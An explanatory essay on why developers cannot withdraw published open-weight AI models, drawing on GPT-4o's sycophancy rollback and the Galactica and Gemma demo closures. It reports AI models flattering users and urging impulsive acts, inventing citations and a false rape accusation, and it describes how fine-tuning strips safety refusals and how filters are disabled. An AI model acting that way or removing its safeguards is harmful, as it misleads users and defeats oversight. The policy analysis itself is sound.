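# Why withdrawal fails for open-weight and downloadable AI models

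## What can be withdrawn once a model has been published

When a company finds that one of its AI models behaves badly, it can withdraw the model by no longer offering it. The effect depends on where the model runs. Some developers keep a model on their own servers and let people use it over the internet, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. If OpenAI switches off a version of ChatGPT, nobody can use that version any more. Other developers publish the model as files that anyone can download. They can later stop distributing the files, but the copies that people have already downloaded still work.

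A common reassurance about AI is that developers correct visible misbehaviour by pulling the product. This fits a service like ChatGPT fairly well, but whether it holds for downloadable models depends on how people store, copy and run them.

### Weights, copies and the people who run them

A modern AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. The developer sets them through training, in which a program feeds the model large numbers of examples and adjusts the weights until the outputs are what the developer wants. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Department of Commerce, describes weights as the values that determine what a model does with an input such as a user's question. The weights are stored in ordinary files. Someone with those files, freely available software and a powerful enough computer can run the model offline without the developer knowing.

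An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call such models "open source", but most releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, produced the framework jointly with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. Neither the missing parts nor the licence makes a difference to withdrawal, because the weights are enough to run the model.

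Most downloads go through hosting sites such as Hugging Face, or Civitai for image models, which store model files and offer them to the public. Developers often use several channels at once. For example, Meta's Llama models were available from Meta's own website, Hugging Face, the data-science site Kaggle and partner companies (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, *Beyond Release*, 2025). Some developers use gating, which requires people to apply or accept terms before they can download a model. Gating controls who gets a first copy, but it places no technical limit on what they do with that copy afterwards.

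The operator of a copy is whoever runs it, such as a hobbyist with a laptop, a hospital that wants to keep patient data on site, or a cloud company that runs the model for thousands of paying customers. OpenAI's help pages tell people who download its open models that they can choose where to host them and must pay for the computing themselves. The cost varies widely. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model takes at least eight high-end graphics processors, which cost about $200,000 not counting the servers, while a small model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 runs on a personal computer. The large model therefore probably has few operators, many of them businesses, while the small one probably has a great many whom nobody could list.

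Operators can also turn a downloaded model into a derivative. They can fine-tune it (train it further on new examples), quantize it (store the weights at lower precision so that it fits on a smaller machine), or merge its weights with those of other models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the models on Hugging Face, instructs annotators to count a model as derived if it reuses another model's weights, but not if it only shares the architecture or code. A derivative therefore still contains the original, and is usually published under a new name and from someone else's account.

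### The demo, the download page, the hosting site and the copies

A developer who regrets a release has four separate things to take back, and different people control them.

| What the developer wants to end | Who can end it | What goes on working |
|---|---|---|
| The demo, a web page on which people use a copy that the developer runs | The developer | Downloads, and every copy elsewhere |
| The developer's own download page, on its website or its account at a hosting site | The developer (and the hosting site, for an account there) | Existing copies, re-uploads and derivatives |
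| Re-uploads and derivatives that others have published on hosting sites | The hosting site, or the person who uploaded them | Existing copies, and the same files on other sites |
| Copies on other people's machines | Each operator, for its own copy | Every copy whose operator does nothing |

Closing a model's demo ends access for people who lack the skill or hardware to run the model themselves. It changes little for everyone else if the files stay up, as they did when Meta closed the demo of its science model Galactica. Deleting the files also prevents new users from getting them from the source. But anyone who kept a copy can publish it again, and the developer cannot remove the re-upload unless the hosting site cooperates.

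Hosting sites can also act without the developer, or against its wishes, as Hugging Face did with GPT-4chan, a model that its maker had trained on posts from the forum 4chan. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025), which maps the family relations among models on Hugging Face, finds that 1,612 of the 33,870 source models it lists had been deleted, a little under 5%. Deleting a model may not achieve much, because it leaves the files of the model's descendants in place. The paper also finds that in most cases where a model has descendants, people download them more often in total than the model itself, often by a wide margin.

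Some models are released without a hosting site. NTIA's example is Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI released over BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders pass pieces of a file directly to one another. Once enough people hold the file, there is no central server from which to remove it. Hosting sites still matter a great deal, because most people look for models there. Solaiman and colleagues count removal from these sites as a way to reduce a model's reach. Tse and colleagues describe distribution platforms and the downstream companies that deploy models as the main remaining points of control once a developer no longer controls access to the model. They add that use restrictions on an original model do not reliably carry over when someone re-uploads a derivative.

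There is little disagreement that published copies cannot be withdrawn. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by a large international group of experts, weights "cannot be recalled" after release. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, write that there is no reliable way to keep existing copies from being used and shared. NTIA notes, however, that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can be sent legal takedown requests. Such a request could plausibly shut down most public access to a model that needs $200,000 of processors, but it would do almost nothing about a model that runs on laptops.

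Fixing a published open-weight model is difficult for the same reason as withdrawing it. A company that hosts its model can fix it for everyone at once. Tse and colleagues note that an update to an open-weight model helps only where downstream developers adopt it, and nothing guarantees that they will.

### A rollback on a company's own servers: GPT-4o in April 2025

None of these layers applies when a company has never published the weights, because it decides which version its users get. It can roll back the model, replacing the running version with an earlier one for all users. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o when it was the default model in ChatGPT.

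According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out an update on 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts, a pattern researchers call sycophancy.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that before the launch, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told colleagues that the new version, known internally as HH, felt off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process. The new version did well on the other tests, and a small share of users had liked it in a trial, so the company released it. OpenAI later described that decision as "the wrong call".

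Users noticed within a day or two and posted examples over the weekend. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality*, describes one in which a person told the chatbot that they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", and it responded with enthusiastic encouragement. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to return to the older version. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, as a stopgap. It started the full rollback on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours to complete it because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. On Tuesday Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow. By late that day ChatGPT was running on the older version for everyone, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls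 back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*.

The full release of the flattering GPT‑4o update lasted about four days. OpenAI's first notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. None of them had to install or agree to anything for the rollback, and nobody could keep the flattering version even if they preferred it.

The rollback fixed less than it appeared to, though. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored, a March update called GG, was one of them. OpenAI could have gone back further but did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The default model became markedly less validating only in August, with GPT-5.

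That same August OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could reverse the GPT-4o update but not the release of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. In the *gpt-oss model card*, published with the release, OpenAI warned that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get around safety refusals, and that it would then be unable to add protections "or to revoke access". If gpt-oss-120b had turned out to flatter its users as HH did, OpenAI could have published corrected files and asked people to switch.

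### The self-correction argument, step by step

The reassurance that developers correct misbehaviour after release is easier to test when its steps stand apart:

1. When a model misbehaves, the misbehaviour becomes visible.
2. A developer that sees its model misbehave wants to stop it.
3. A developer that wants to stop it can stop it.
4. So misbehaving models do not stay in use.

The GPT-4o episode follows this course but departs from it somewhat at step 2, because OpenAI launched despite its testers' unease and then settled for a version that was itself too flattering. OpenAI drew a similar lesson, writing that real-world use helps it spot problems its tests miss and promising to "keep moving quickly to fix issues".

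Published weights put step 3 in doubt. "Stop it" can mean that the developer stops offering the model or that people stop using it. For a hosted model, these are the same event. The developer of an open-weight model can close its demo, delete its files and ask hosting sites for help, but it cannot reach the copies people have already downloaded. The conclusion in step 4 is about use, so the argument needs the second meaning. The first meaning supports only the much weaker conclusion that developers do not keep offering misbehaving models.

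How much weaker the conclusion is depends partly on the facts. Casper and colleagues grant that ending a service can make a model much less accessible. If nearly everyone stops using a withdrawn model, the weaker conclusion might be good enough for many purposes, though not for a fault that a handful of determined people could exploit. Either way, the power to stop a copy now lies with its operator, and the argument as it stands has no premise about what operators see or want.

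Publishing a model's weights also weakens step 1, though less badly. OpenAI spent the two days after the GPT-4o launch watching early usage and user feedback. Developers of open-weight models, Tse and colleagues write, cannot monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace misuse back to its source. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists the loss of monitoring alongside the loss of the power to rescind access as consequences of making weights public. A complaint about a chatbot that another firm has built on an open-weight model may well go to that firm and never reach the model's developer.

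Publication also makes some faults easier to find. Outside researchers can examine the weights directly and check the developer's claims against what the model does, which they cannot do with a hosted model. Tse and colleagues count this among the main benefits of open release. But these researchers examine the published file, and a derivative may misbehave in ways the original never did, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the new training data are harmless. Somebody may come across a derivative on a hosting site, but if its operator runs it privately, the developer would probably learn of the problem only by accident or from the news.

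## Three views on whether a published model can still be corrected

People who write about open-weight models mostly agree that a developer cannot recall the copies others have downloaded, but they disagree about how much this matters. Some conclude that withdrawal no longer corrects anything, so a developer has to get the model right before publishing it. Others think withdrawal still helps, because few people will look for a model once its developer and the hosting sites have stopped offering it. A third group expects the correction to come from outside the developer, as researchers find faults, someone publishes a repaired version and better models replace the original.

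A person can hold more than one of these views. OpenAI has warned that release is irreversible and has also signed a letter praising open weights, without contradicting itself.

### Release as a one-way step

On 11 July 2025, about a week before OpenAI was due to publish its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, Sam Altman postponed the launch to allow more safety tests. He wrote on X that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", and that this was new for the company (Gizmodo, 2025). Aidan Clark, OpenAI's head of research according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025), said, "This one can't be deprecated." A company can deprecate a model on its own servers by retiring it and moving its users to another, whether or not they agree.

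NTIA had set out the reasoning a year earlier, in a 2024 report required by a presidential executive order. It wrote that a developer that publishes a model "cannot rescind access to the weights". Because it is hard to "un-release" a model, NTIA concluded that restrictions on release will work best on models that nobody has published yet. But the evidence that would justify a restriction may arrive too late, because most research on what these models can do uses models that are already published. NTIA adds that late evidence is a problem for closed models too. However, a company that learns something alarming about a model on its own servers can still act on it.

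Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) are concerned about the same delay in *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. They write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". They acknowledge that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of such models, but argue that "this absence should not be mistaken for evidence of safety". Capabilities are growing quickly and few people track them in advance, so people may learn that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after it has been published and misused. The report therefore puts the burden of proof on developers, who should publish a model's weights only if there is credible evidence that the risks can be managed. Models that fall short could still be made available in more restricted ways.

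The argument covers safeguards as well as weights. When a company runs a model on its own servers, much of the protection is outside the model. A filter, which may itself be a smaller model, checks each request and answer and blocks those that break the rules. Users can't access these filters. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, as Meta did with Llama Guard, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use it. Casper and colleagues call such tools very valuable to release and also "trivial" for users to disable.

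Watermarks, hidden signals that mark text or images as machine-made, have the same weakness when separate software inserts them, because the operator can run the model without that software. *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) points this out; it was published by Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil-society groups. A better filter written after release, like corrected weights, helps only where operators install it, and those who want the harmful output have no reason to.

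Safeguards inside the weights are harder to remove, though not by much. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and an operator can train the refusals away. Casper and colleagues report that when independent testers attack the most tamper-resistant methods, the protection lasts for only a few hundred steps of further training. Even thousands of steps might take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a 2025 post by the British government's AI testing body, describes joint work with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford in which this was over ten times more effective at resisting malicious fine-tuning than defences added after training. A model trained this way can still answer questions about biological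 threats if its user supplies a textbook or paper containing the answer. Because developers must filter the data before they train the model, this finding also favours dealing with faults before release.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, restated the view on 27 July 2026, during an argument in Washington about Chinese open-weight models. He wrote on Anthropic's website that models anyone can download may carry more risk than closed ones, because it is very hard to put guardrails on them or monitor their use, and "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". He asks for mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release, but he does not want a ban. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and thinks that stopping US businesses from using the others would do nothing about the people likely to misuse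 them.

Anthropic and OpenAI earn their money mainly from closed models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), published five days before Amodei's post, described the two companies as aligned in warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and noted that closed-model companies stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. This financial interest is a reason to examine their estimates of the risk closely, but it has little bearing on the claim about withdrawal, which companies that champion open weights also accept.

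What that claim implies depends on the fault. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one working copy, but a fault like the flattery in GPT-4o does harm roughly in proportion to the number of people who talk to the model. If a withdrawn open-weight model with that fault lost 99 of every 100 users, most of the harm would stop even though every downloaded copy still worked.

### Making a model hard to find and hard to run

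The case for withdrawal starts with how a model comes into mass use. GitHub, a site where programmers share code and models, argued in a comment on NTIA's inquiry that people overestimate how available a public file is and that "the default state is obscurity". Someone has to learn that a model exists, find the files and work out how to run them. Online platforms control most of that process, so they can make it harder. GitHub had an interest in the answer, since it is such a platform and in the same comment opposed government restrictions on open release, citing a lack of evidence.

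Gorwa and Veale (2023) give a more detached account of this influence in *Moderating model marketplaces*, a study of Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai. They observe that many such sites not only store files but also let visitors query a model in the browser or set it up on a rented server with little technical skill. A site can therefore intervene without deleting a model, by switching off the browser version, requiring users to apply for access or attaching warnings. Gorwa and Veale suggest that governments could treat these sites as a "regulatory access point", a place to apply rules to a market whose users are too scattered to regulate one by one.

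They also explain why the sites find this hard. A social network moderating a post judges a fixed piece of content, whereas a model can produce endless different content. Someone could use the same files to research hate speech detection or to run a harassment campaign. When Gorwa and Veale wrote, the sites were making these decisions under their own rules, without clear guidance from law or policy.

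In November 2024, Partnership on AI recommended that developers and hosting sites adopt policies "to recall a model", with criteria for when to stop hosting it and when to change its licence to limit or forbid further use. It uses "recall" in a narrow sense, conceding in the same passage that developers "will in effect be unable to decommission AI systems that others build" on published weights. It also lists milder measures for hosting sites, such as keeping a model out of search results and recommendations or suspending an uploader's account. It admits that enforcement relies on people logging in, so it reaches uploaders more effectively than downloaders.

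*Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) reports on an earlier workshop, held by Partnership on AI with GitHub in April 2024, about which organisations could take which steps to reduce risk. It uses sexual images made without the subject's consent as an example. The developer can screen its training data, and people who adapt the model can add filters. Hosting sites can remove models tailored to produce such images, app makers can build in detection and a way to report abuse, and social networks can limit the spread of the images. None of these steps depends on deleting every copy of the model. Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang accept that a closed model gives its developer "more direct levers", and cite research suggesting that when many parties share a task, it can happen that none of them takes responsibility for it.

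They distinguish people who misuse models deliberately, for example by stripping out the safeguards, from people who are reckless, who act on bad information or do not think about the consequences. This distinction helps to show where withdrawal should work. A small firm that puts a faulty model into a customer-service product probably belongs in the reckless group. If the download page disappears and a notice explains why, the firm may well drop the model or never adopt it. A deliberate misuser will treat the same notice as a minor inconvenience, and might even learn from it that the model can do something interesting.

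Companies that run open-weight models for other people can act more directly than a site that only offers files. According to Partnership on AI, a hosting site that runs a model for its visitors can see how they use it and enforce its own terms, but may be unable to monitor copies that people run at home. This control matters most for the large models that few people can afford to run themselves. How much of a model's use a withdrawal could end depends on the extent to which users prefer cloud versions to local ones, which Partnership on AI describes as "unclear".

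Harmful models may also fall out of use over time. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute write that "halting download access can still slow proliferation". They add that a developer can make a harmful model obsolete sooner by replacing it with a safer version. New users would then find only the replacement, and existing operators would have a reason to switch if it also did their tasks better. There is some evidence consistent with this, since Özcan and colleagues found that five of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025 were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. But download counts measure only current downloads, so they would miss a hospital that installed a model in 2023 and still runs that copy.

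Another reason not to rely on withdrawal is that, according to Casper and colleagues, Hugging Face and similar platforms can struggle to identify and remove models that break their rules, partly because there are so many of them. The UK AI Security Institute's researchers chose filtering the training data and giving auditors full access to a model as the two most important techniques, rather than withdrawal. Developers can use both before release.

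### Repair by outsiders and by better models

The most prominent recent defence of open weights is an industry letter dated 24 July 2026, published as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its signatories were responding to reports that US officials might bar American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The reports followed the strong debut of one such model, Kimi K3. Microsoft, Meta and others signed first, and Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft then posted an expanded list that included OpenAI. The list later grew to more than 270 organisations, including Google, Nvidia, Amazon, Mistral, Hugging Face, GitHub and the research group EleutherAI. Anthropic is not on it, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called it the most prominent holdout.

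The signatories concede that withdrawal fails, because released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that openness allows a different kind of correction, in which many researchers and developers can "examine their behavior, identify vulnerabilities, develop safeguards, and improve them over time". In their view, closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and relying on a handful of them would create a few single points of failure. They also argue that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as those the attackers use. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, summarized this argument when he shared the letter on X, writing, "Open models strengthen safety and cybersecurity."

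The strongest point in this case is that outsiders can repair a published model, as well as examine it, without waiting for the developer. The fine-tuning that removes safeguards can also add them. Srikumar and colleagues observe that fine-tuning can make a model safer or less safe, depending on who does it and how. Other people can publish a repaired derivative even if the original developer has lost interest or gone bankrupt. Users of a hosted model cannot examine or adjust its weights, so when OpenAI restored a version of GPT-4o that was itself too flattering, dissatisfied users could only wait for the company to act again. Casper and colleagues, who emphasize the difficulties of managing open-weight models, also credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the best available.

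The signatories support their claim mainly by analogy with open-source software, which they argue showed that transparency can be more secure than secrecy. The analogy holds better for finding faults than for fixing them. A programmer who finds a bug can often trace it to a line of code and correct it. A model's weights contain no such line, so the usual repair is more training, which can bring out new faults while it removes the old one. Patches for both software and models protect only those who install them, but many programs check for updates automatically, whereas a downloaded weights file does not. The letter gives no example of outsiders repairing a published model and its users moving to the repaired version. Its signatories include companies that sell chips, rent out servers and host models, all of which gain when more people run open weights.

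Amodei agreed with much of the letter, including its points about competition and customers' control, but rejected its argument on safety. He doubted that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that broad access necessarily favours defenders: "It seems at least as likely to me that the opposite will be true." In biology, he fears that a capable enough model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while producing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. In such a case, outside researchers could find the fault at once, but that would not help, because the repair would have to reach the attacker's copy. He wants testing before release to settle the question for each model.

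Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and the founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, made an older and more modest version of the argument in *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident* (November 2022). He wrote this letter to his readers the week after Meta opened and then closed the demo of Galactica, its science model. In it, he listed racist algorithms and toxic chatbots among the field's past failures and wrote that "each was a chance to learn from the incident and get better". He was describing lessons that AI developers would apply to their next systems, and did not claim that anyone would repair Galactica.

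Ng agrees only partly with the signatories of the 2026 letter. In his own letter, he gave the researchers "kudos" for withdrawing the model promptly, but would have preferred a more thorough assessment before the demo opened, perhaps through trials with limited access. He also declined to recommend "move fast and break things" for any product that could do significant harm. He therefore supports learning from mistakes but still wants care before release. He treats closing the demo as withdrawing the model, though it is disputed whether a model with published weights can be withdrawn that way.

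### The questions on which the views part

Five questions separate these positions, and all of them are at least partly questions of fact.

1. Do copies survive a withdrawal? Nobody denies that some can. The dispute is over how many survive and how easily a newcomer can get one. NTIA's reasoning suggests that determined people will keep passing the files around, and GitHub's that most people will never come across them. What would help to decide it is how soon re-uploads appear, and whether they appear on the sites where people normally look.

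2. Do people keep using the copies? The UK AI Security Institute's hope that a safer replacement will make a harmful model obsolete assumes that operators move on. They may not, if the replacement is worse at something they value or if the fault is what attracted them. A flattering chatbot could keep its admirers for that reason. For misuse by a few people, falling popularity settles little, since the remaining users may be the dangerous ones.

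3. Can anyone compel deletion? Özcan and colleagues consider the terms of open-weight licences often hard to enforce. Partnership on AI adds that usually only the rights holder or its agent can enforce them at all, and that someone may have to find the money. Still, its advice to change a model's licence after release would mean more if a court were willing to back the change.

4. Do operators stop by themselves? None of the three views has much to say about this. Srikumar and colleagues say only that the parties involved differ in their incentives, their awareness of problems and their control. An operator with paying customers has a reputation to protect and will hear complaints. Someone who runs a model alone at home may never learn that its developer regretted publishing it.

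5. Does the next release improve? Ng expects developers to learn from failures, and the signatories of the industry letter expect outsiders to speed this up. The developer has the power to bring it about, unlike the recall of old copies, but may lack the inclination. The benefit also depends on the second question, because a better successor corrects the fault only for people who switch to it.

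## Closing the demo while the weights stay public: Galactica and Gemma

Meta's researchers had closed only Galactica's web demo when Andrew Ng praised them for withdrawing the model. News reports also blurred this distinction. Computing's headline, *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch*, was typical, although anyone could still download the model, and still could in July 2026. In 2025 Google removed its Gemma model from one of its websites, and headlines again announced that a company had pulled its AI. Neither company took down the model files, which a withdrawal would have required.

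### Galactica, 15 to 17 November 2022

The Meta team behind Papers with Code, a site that pairs research papers with their code, built Galactica as a language model for scientists. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) argued in *Galactica* that search engines only point people to resources such as Wikipedia, which depend on costly human work, whereas a language model could write the literature review or encyclopedia article itself. They trained it on 106 billion tokens (word fragments), about 83% of them from 48 million scientific papers and the rest mostly from code, reference works and databases. Its five versions ranged from 125 million to 120 billion weights. When asked for 434 well-known equations by name, the largest version got 68.2% right, compared with 49.0% for the version of GPT-3 that the team tested.

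In *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, the information page for the largest version of Galactica, Meta warned that the model was "often prone to hallucination", meaning that it states falsehoods as facts. Meta added that training on good academic text does not prevent this, and cautioned against using the model in finished products without safeguards.

Meta opened the demo on Tuesday 15 November. That day its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, tweeted that Galactica would take typed text and "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything". *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism* (2022), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, quotes an MIT Technology Review article that includes the tweet.

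Scientists and journalists tried the Galactica demo and posted the results. Michael Black, director of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, wrote that every answer he received was wrong or biased but "sounded right and authoritative". According to Vice's *Facebook pulls its new AI for science because it's broken and terrible*, some of the generated texts credited real researchers with papers that do not exist. Silicon UK's *Meta Galactica AI Model Suspended After Problems* reproduces worse examples listed by Tristan Greene, a reporter for the technology site TNW, including a wiki entry on the benefits of suicide, research papers recommending crushed glass as food, and incorrect instructions for making napalm. Other outputs were only absurd, such as an article described in Futurism's *Language Moron* about a Soviet bear named Bars that supposedly flew on Sputnik 2.

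The demo's content filter blocked legitimate topics and let through dangerous ones. Willie Agnew, a computer scientist, found that "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS" produced no results. Users who hit the filter saw a message asking them to try again and remember that this was a scientific language model. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) reports that the demo would not produce an article on naked mole rats but gave simple steps for making a fertilizer bomb.

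Early on Thursday 17 November, Meta took the demo down. Papers with Code thanked people for their feedback on Twitter and wrote that it had "paused the demo for now". LeCun was less gracious: "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" According to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022), he also argued that critics had mistaken a demo for a finished product. He saw it as a convenience for people writing papers, like a driving assistant for drivers.

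Meta released the Galactica demo on a Tuesday and withdrew it that Thursday. Ng counted this as two days, while most news reports counted three, which is also right if the launch day is included.

### What happened to Galactica's weights

More importantly, the reports also disagree about who could still use Galactica. After announcing the pause, Papers with Code wrote that its models were "available for researchers who want to learn more about the work". *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* took this to mean that only researchers who asked could have them. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre that studies automated decision-making, reported that anyone could still use the model's code. The notice could mean either, since it doesn't make clear whether access was limited to researchers or they were just the expected audience.

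The files show that the second reading is correct. Taylor and colleagues announced in their paper that they were open-sourcing the model "for the benefit of the scientific community". They had limited the largest version to a size that would run on a single server of Nvidia A100 processors, so that other people could use it. On the day of the launch, they published a code repository with a package that anyone could install with one command, and a few lines of code that fetch and run the model. The weights were also on Hugging Face, in Meta's own account. On 19 November, a member of the Lean community's forum for mathematicians wrote that the demo was offline "but models still available" and linked to the repository (*Zulip Chat Archive*, 2022).

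According to the change log of Meta's *galactica-120b* (2022) page on Hugging Face, the first upload was on 16 November, the day before the demo closed. On 18 November a Hugging Face employee switched off the page's widget, which let visitors try the model in their browser, but the files stayed on the page. The log doesn't include a reason for switching off the widget. Hugging Face may have been following Meta's lead, or may not have wanted to pay for running so large a model.

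On 6 December, nearly three weeks after the demo closed, Marcin Kardas, the paper's second author, converted the weights of the 30-billion-parameter version to a format that stores each number in two bytes, according to the log of Meta's *galactica-30b* (2022). This format makes a model smaller to download and easier to run. A team trying to withdraw Galactica would be unlikely to make that change.

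Meta changed the README in Papers with Code's *galai*, the code package. An early copy has the sentence "A demo is available at galactica.org", which the later version changes to offer "More information" at that address. The Papers with Code package page still listed all five models in July 2026 and pointed users to the weights on Hugging Face. Ecosyste.ms' *Model API for GALACTICA*, a catalogue record of the repository, dates the repository's last change to March 2023, so Meta seems to have stopped maintaining the code without taking it down.

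In late July 2026 the largest Galactica model was still on Meta's Hugging Face account. The licence forbids commercial use, but the page has no application form and its instructions load the model directly by name. Hugging Face counted 701 downloads of this version in the preceding month, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a model of about the same size, gets millions a month.

Copies and derivatives are available elsewhere too. Microsoft's Azure cloud catalogue still listed the smallest version in May 2026, as *facebook-galactica-125m* (2023). Researchers at Ohio State University trained the 6.7-billion-parameter version further on chemistry, described the result in a 2024 paper, and still offered it in June 2026 as OSU NLP's *LlaSMol-Galactica-6.7B*. Hugging Face does not track downloads for that model. A hobbyist also trained a Galactica derivative to produce written-out reasoning, running a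 single graphics card for days. Its page, *What is Galactic Reasoning?*, showed four downloads in a month. People have kept building on Galactica since the demo closed, though the visible traffic is small.

### Gemma, October and November 2025

Gemma is Google's family of open-weight models. Google also let people use it in AI Studio, a website where developers can try Google's models before building them into their own software. Anyone who signed in could type a question there, so AI Studio served as a demo even though Google did not intend it for the general public.

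The complaint came from Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. At a hearing of the Senate Commerce Committee, she had questioned a Google representative about news articles, invented by Gemma, that linked her and the conservative activist Robby Starbuck to child abuse. She then found another false answer. According to Business Ghana's *Google pulls Gemma from AI Studio*, when asked "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?", Gemma described an accusation by a state trooper during a 1987 campaign for the state senate. No such accusation exists, and the campaign took place in 1998. Gemma's supporting links led to error pages and unrelated articles.

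Blackburn set this out in a letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and published it on Friday 31 October 2025. Late that day, Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio. Whitwam (2025) wrote in *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint* that the company was vague about its reasons but that the change appeared to be tied to the letter. Google may also have been responding to a related lawsuit that Starbuck had brought, which Outlook Business mentions in *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio*.

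Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) reports Google's explanation that people had misused a tool for developers, and that it had never meant Gemma for consumers with factual questions. Developers could therefore keep using Gemma through the API, which lets other programs send requests to a model on Google's servers. The published weights also stayed available.

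Senator Marsha Blackburn objected to Google's reply in a second letter on 21 November, which her office made public through *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025). By her account, Google called such inventions unavoidable in all language models and considered the removal from AI Studio a sufficient remedy, but acknowledged that developers still had full access to Gemma. She wrote that developers had already put the same weights into hundreds of applications, that the removal "does nothing" to stop them, and that the model "has not been contained".

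She is right about the mechanics, but her evidence about the size of the problem is weaker. She wrote that more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma, but this is probably a count of downloads, and one person or company can download a model many times. Her office's release names no application that repeated the false allegation to a user. Some probably would if asked, because they use the same weights, but a developer can add a filter or a search tool that changes the answer.

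Those additions also affect her other main argument, that Google knew how to prevent the fault and had chosen to leave the protection out of Gemma. Her evidence was that Gemini, Google's flagship product, did not invent an accusation when she asked it the same question. But Gemini is a hosted product, so Google can surround it with safeguards that it could not enforce on a downloaded file. The comparison shows that Google can avoid this answer in a system it controls, but not that it could have built the same reliability into Gemma's weights. A fairer test might still show that Google could have done better with Gemma.

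Blackburn ended with a demand: "Shut your AI models down completely until you can control them." Google could shut down Gemini. It could also have gone much further with Gemma by closing the API and deleting its own download pages, but the copies inside other companies' software would have kept running.

### What the closures achieved

Both closures ended casual use of the model on the developer's own website, which mattered because such use had brought the faults to public attention. Greene and Black needed only a browser to produce their examples. After 17 November 2022, anyone who wanted a new example from Galactica had to install the code, find a computer with enough memory and learn how to prompt the model. Galactica was not trained to follow instructions, so the package's documentation describes special markers for getting a citation or a worked solution.

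Hardware also limited which versions of Galactica an amateur could keep using. At two bytes per weight, the smallest is a 250-megabyte file that runs on almost anything, but it recalled only 0.5% of the equations in the team's test. The 6.7-billion-parameter version recalled 41.7% and needs about 13 gigabytes, which a good home computer can handle. The largest and best version needs about 240 gigabytes, so running it took a server.

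This fits GitHub's argument that a public file is obscure by default, as do Galactica's 701 monthly downloads. But the download count doesn't show how much closing the demo contributed to the low use. Galactica is almost four years old and newer models do its job better, so its use would probably have dwindled even if the demo had stayed open. Hugging Face's page shows only the latest month's downloads, so there is no figure there from before the closure to compare.

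Closing the Galactica demo also removed its safeguards, a drawback the critics did not mention. The filter seems to have been part of the demo only, since the published instructions for running the model on one's own machine contain nothing like it. The demo page also carried four disclaimers about hallucination, according to a Galactica author's recollections quoted a year later in Willison (2023). The version Meta left up had only a warning on its model card. The filter was poor, but people who kept using Galactica had none unless they added their own.

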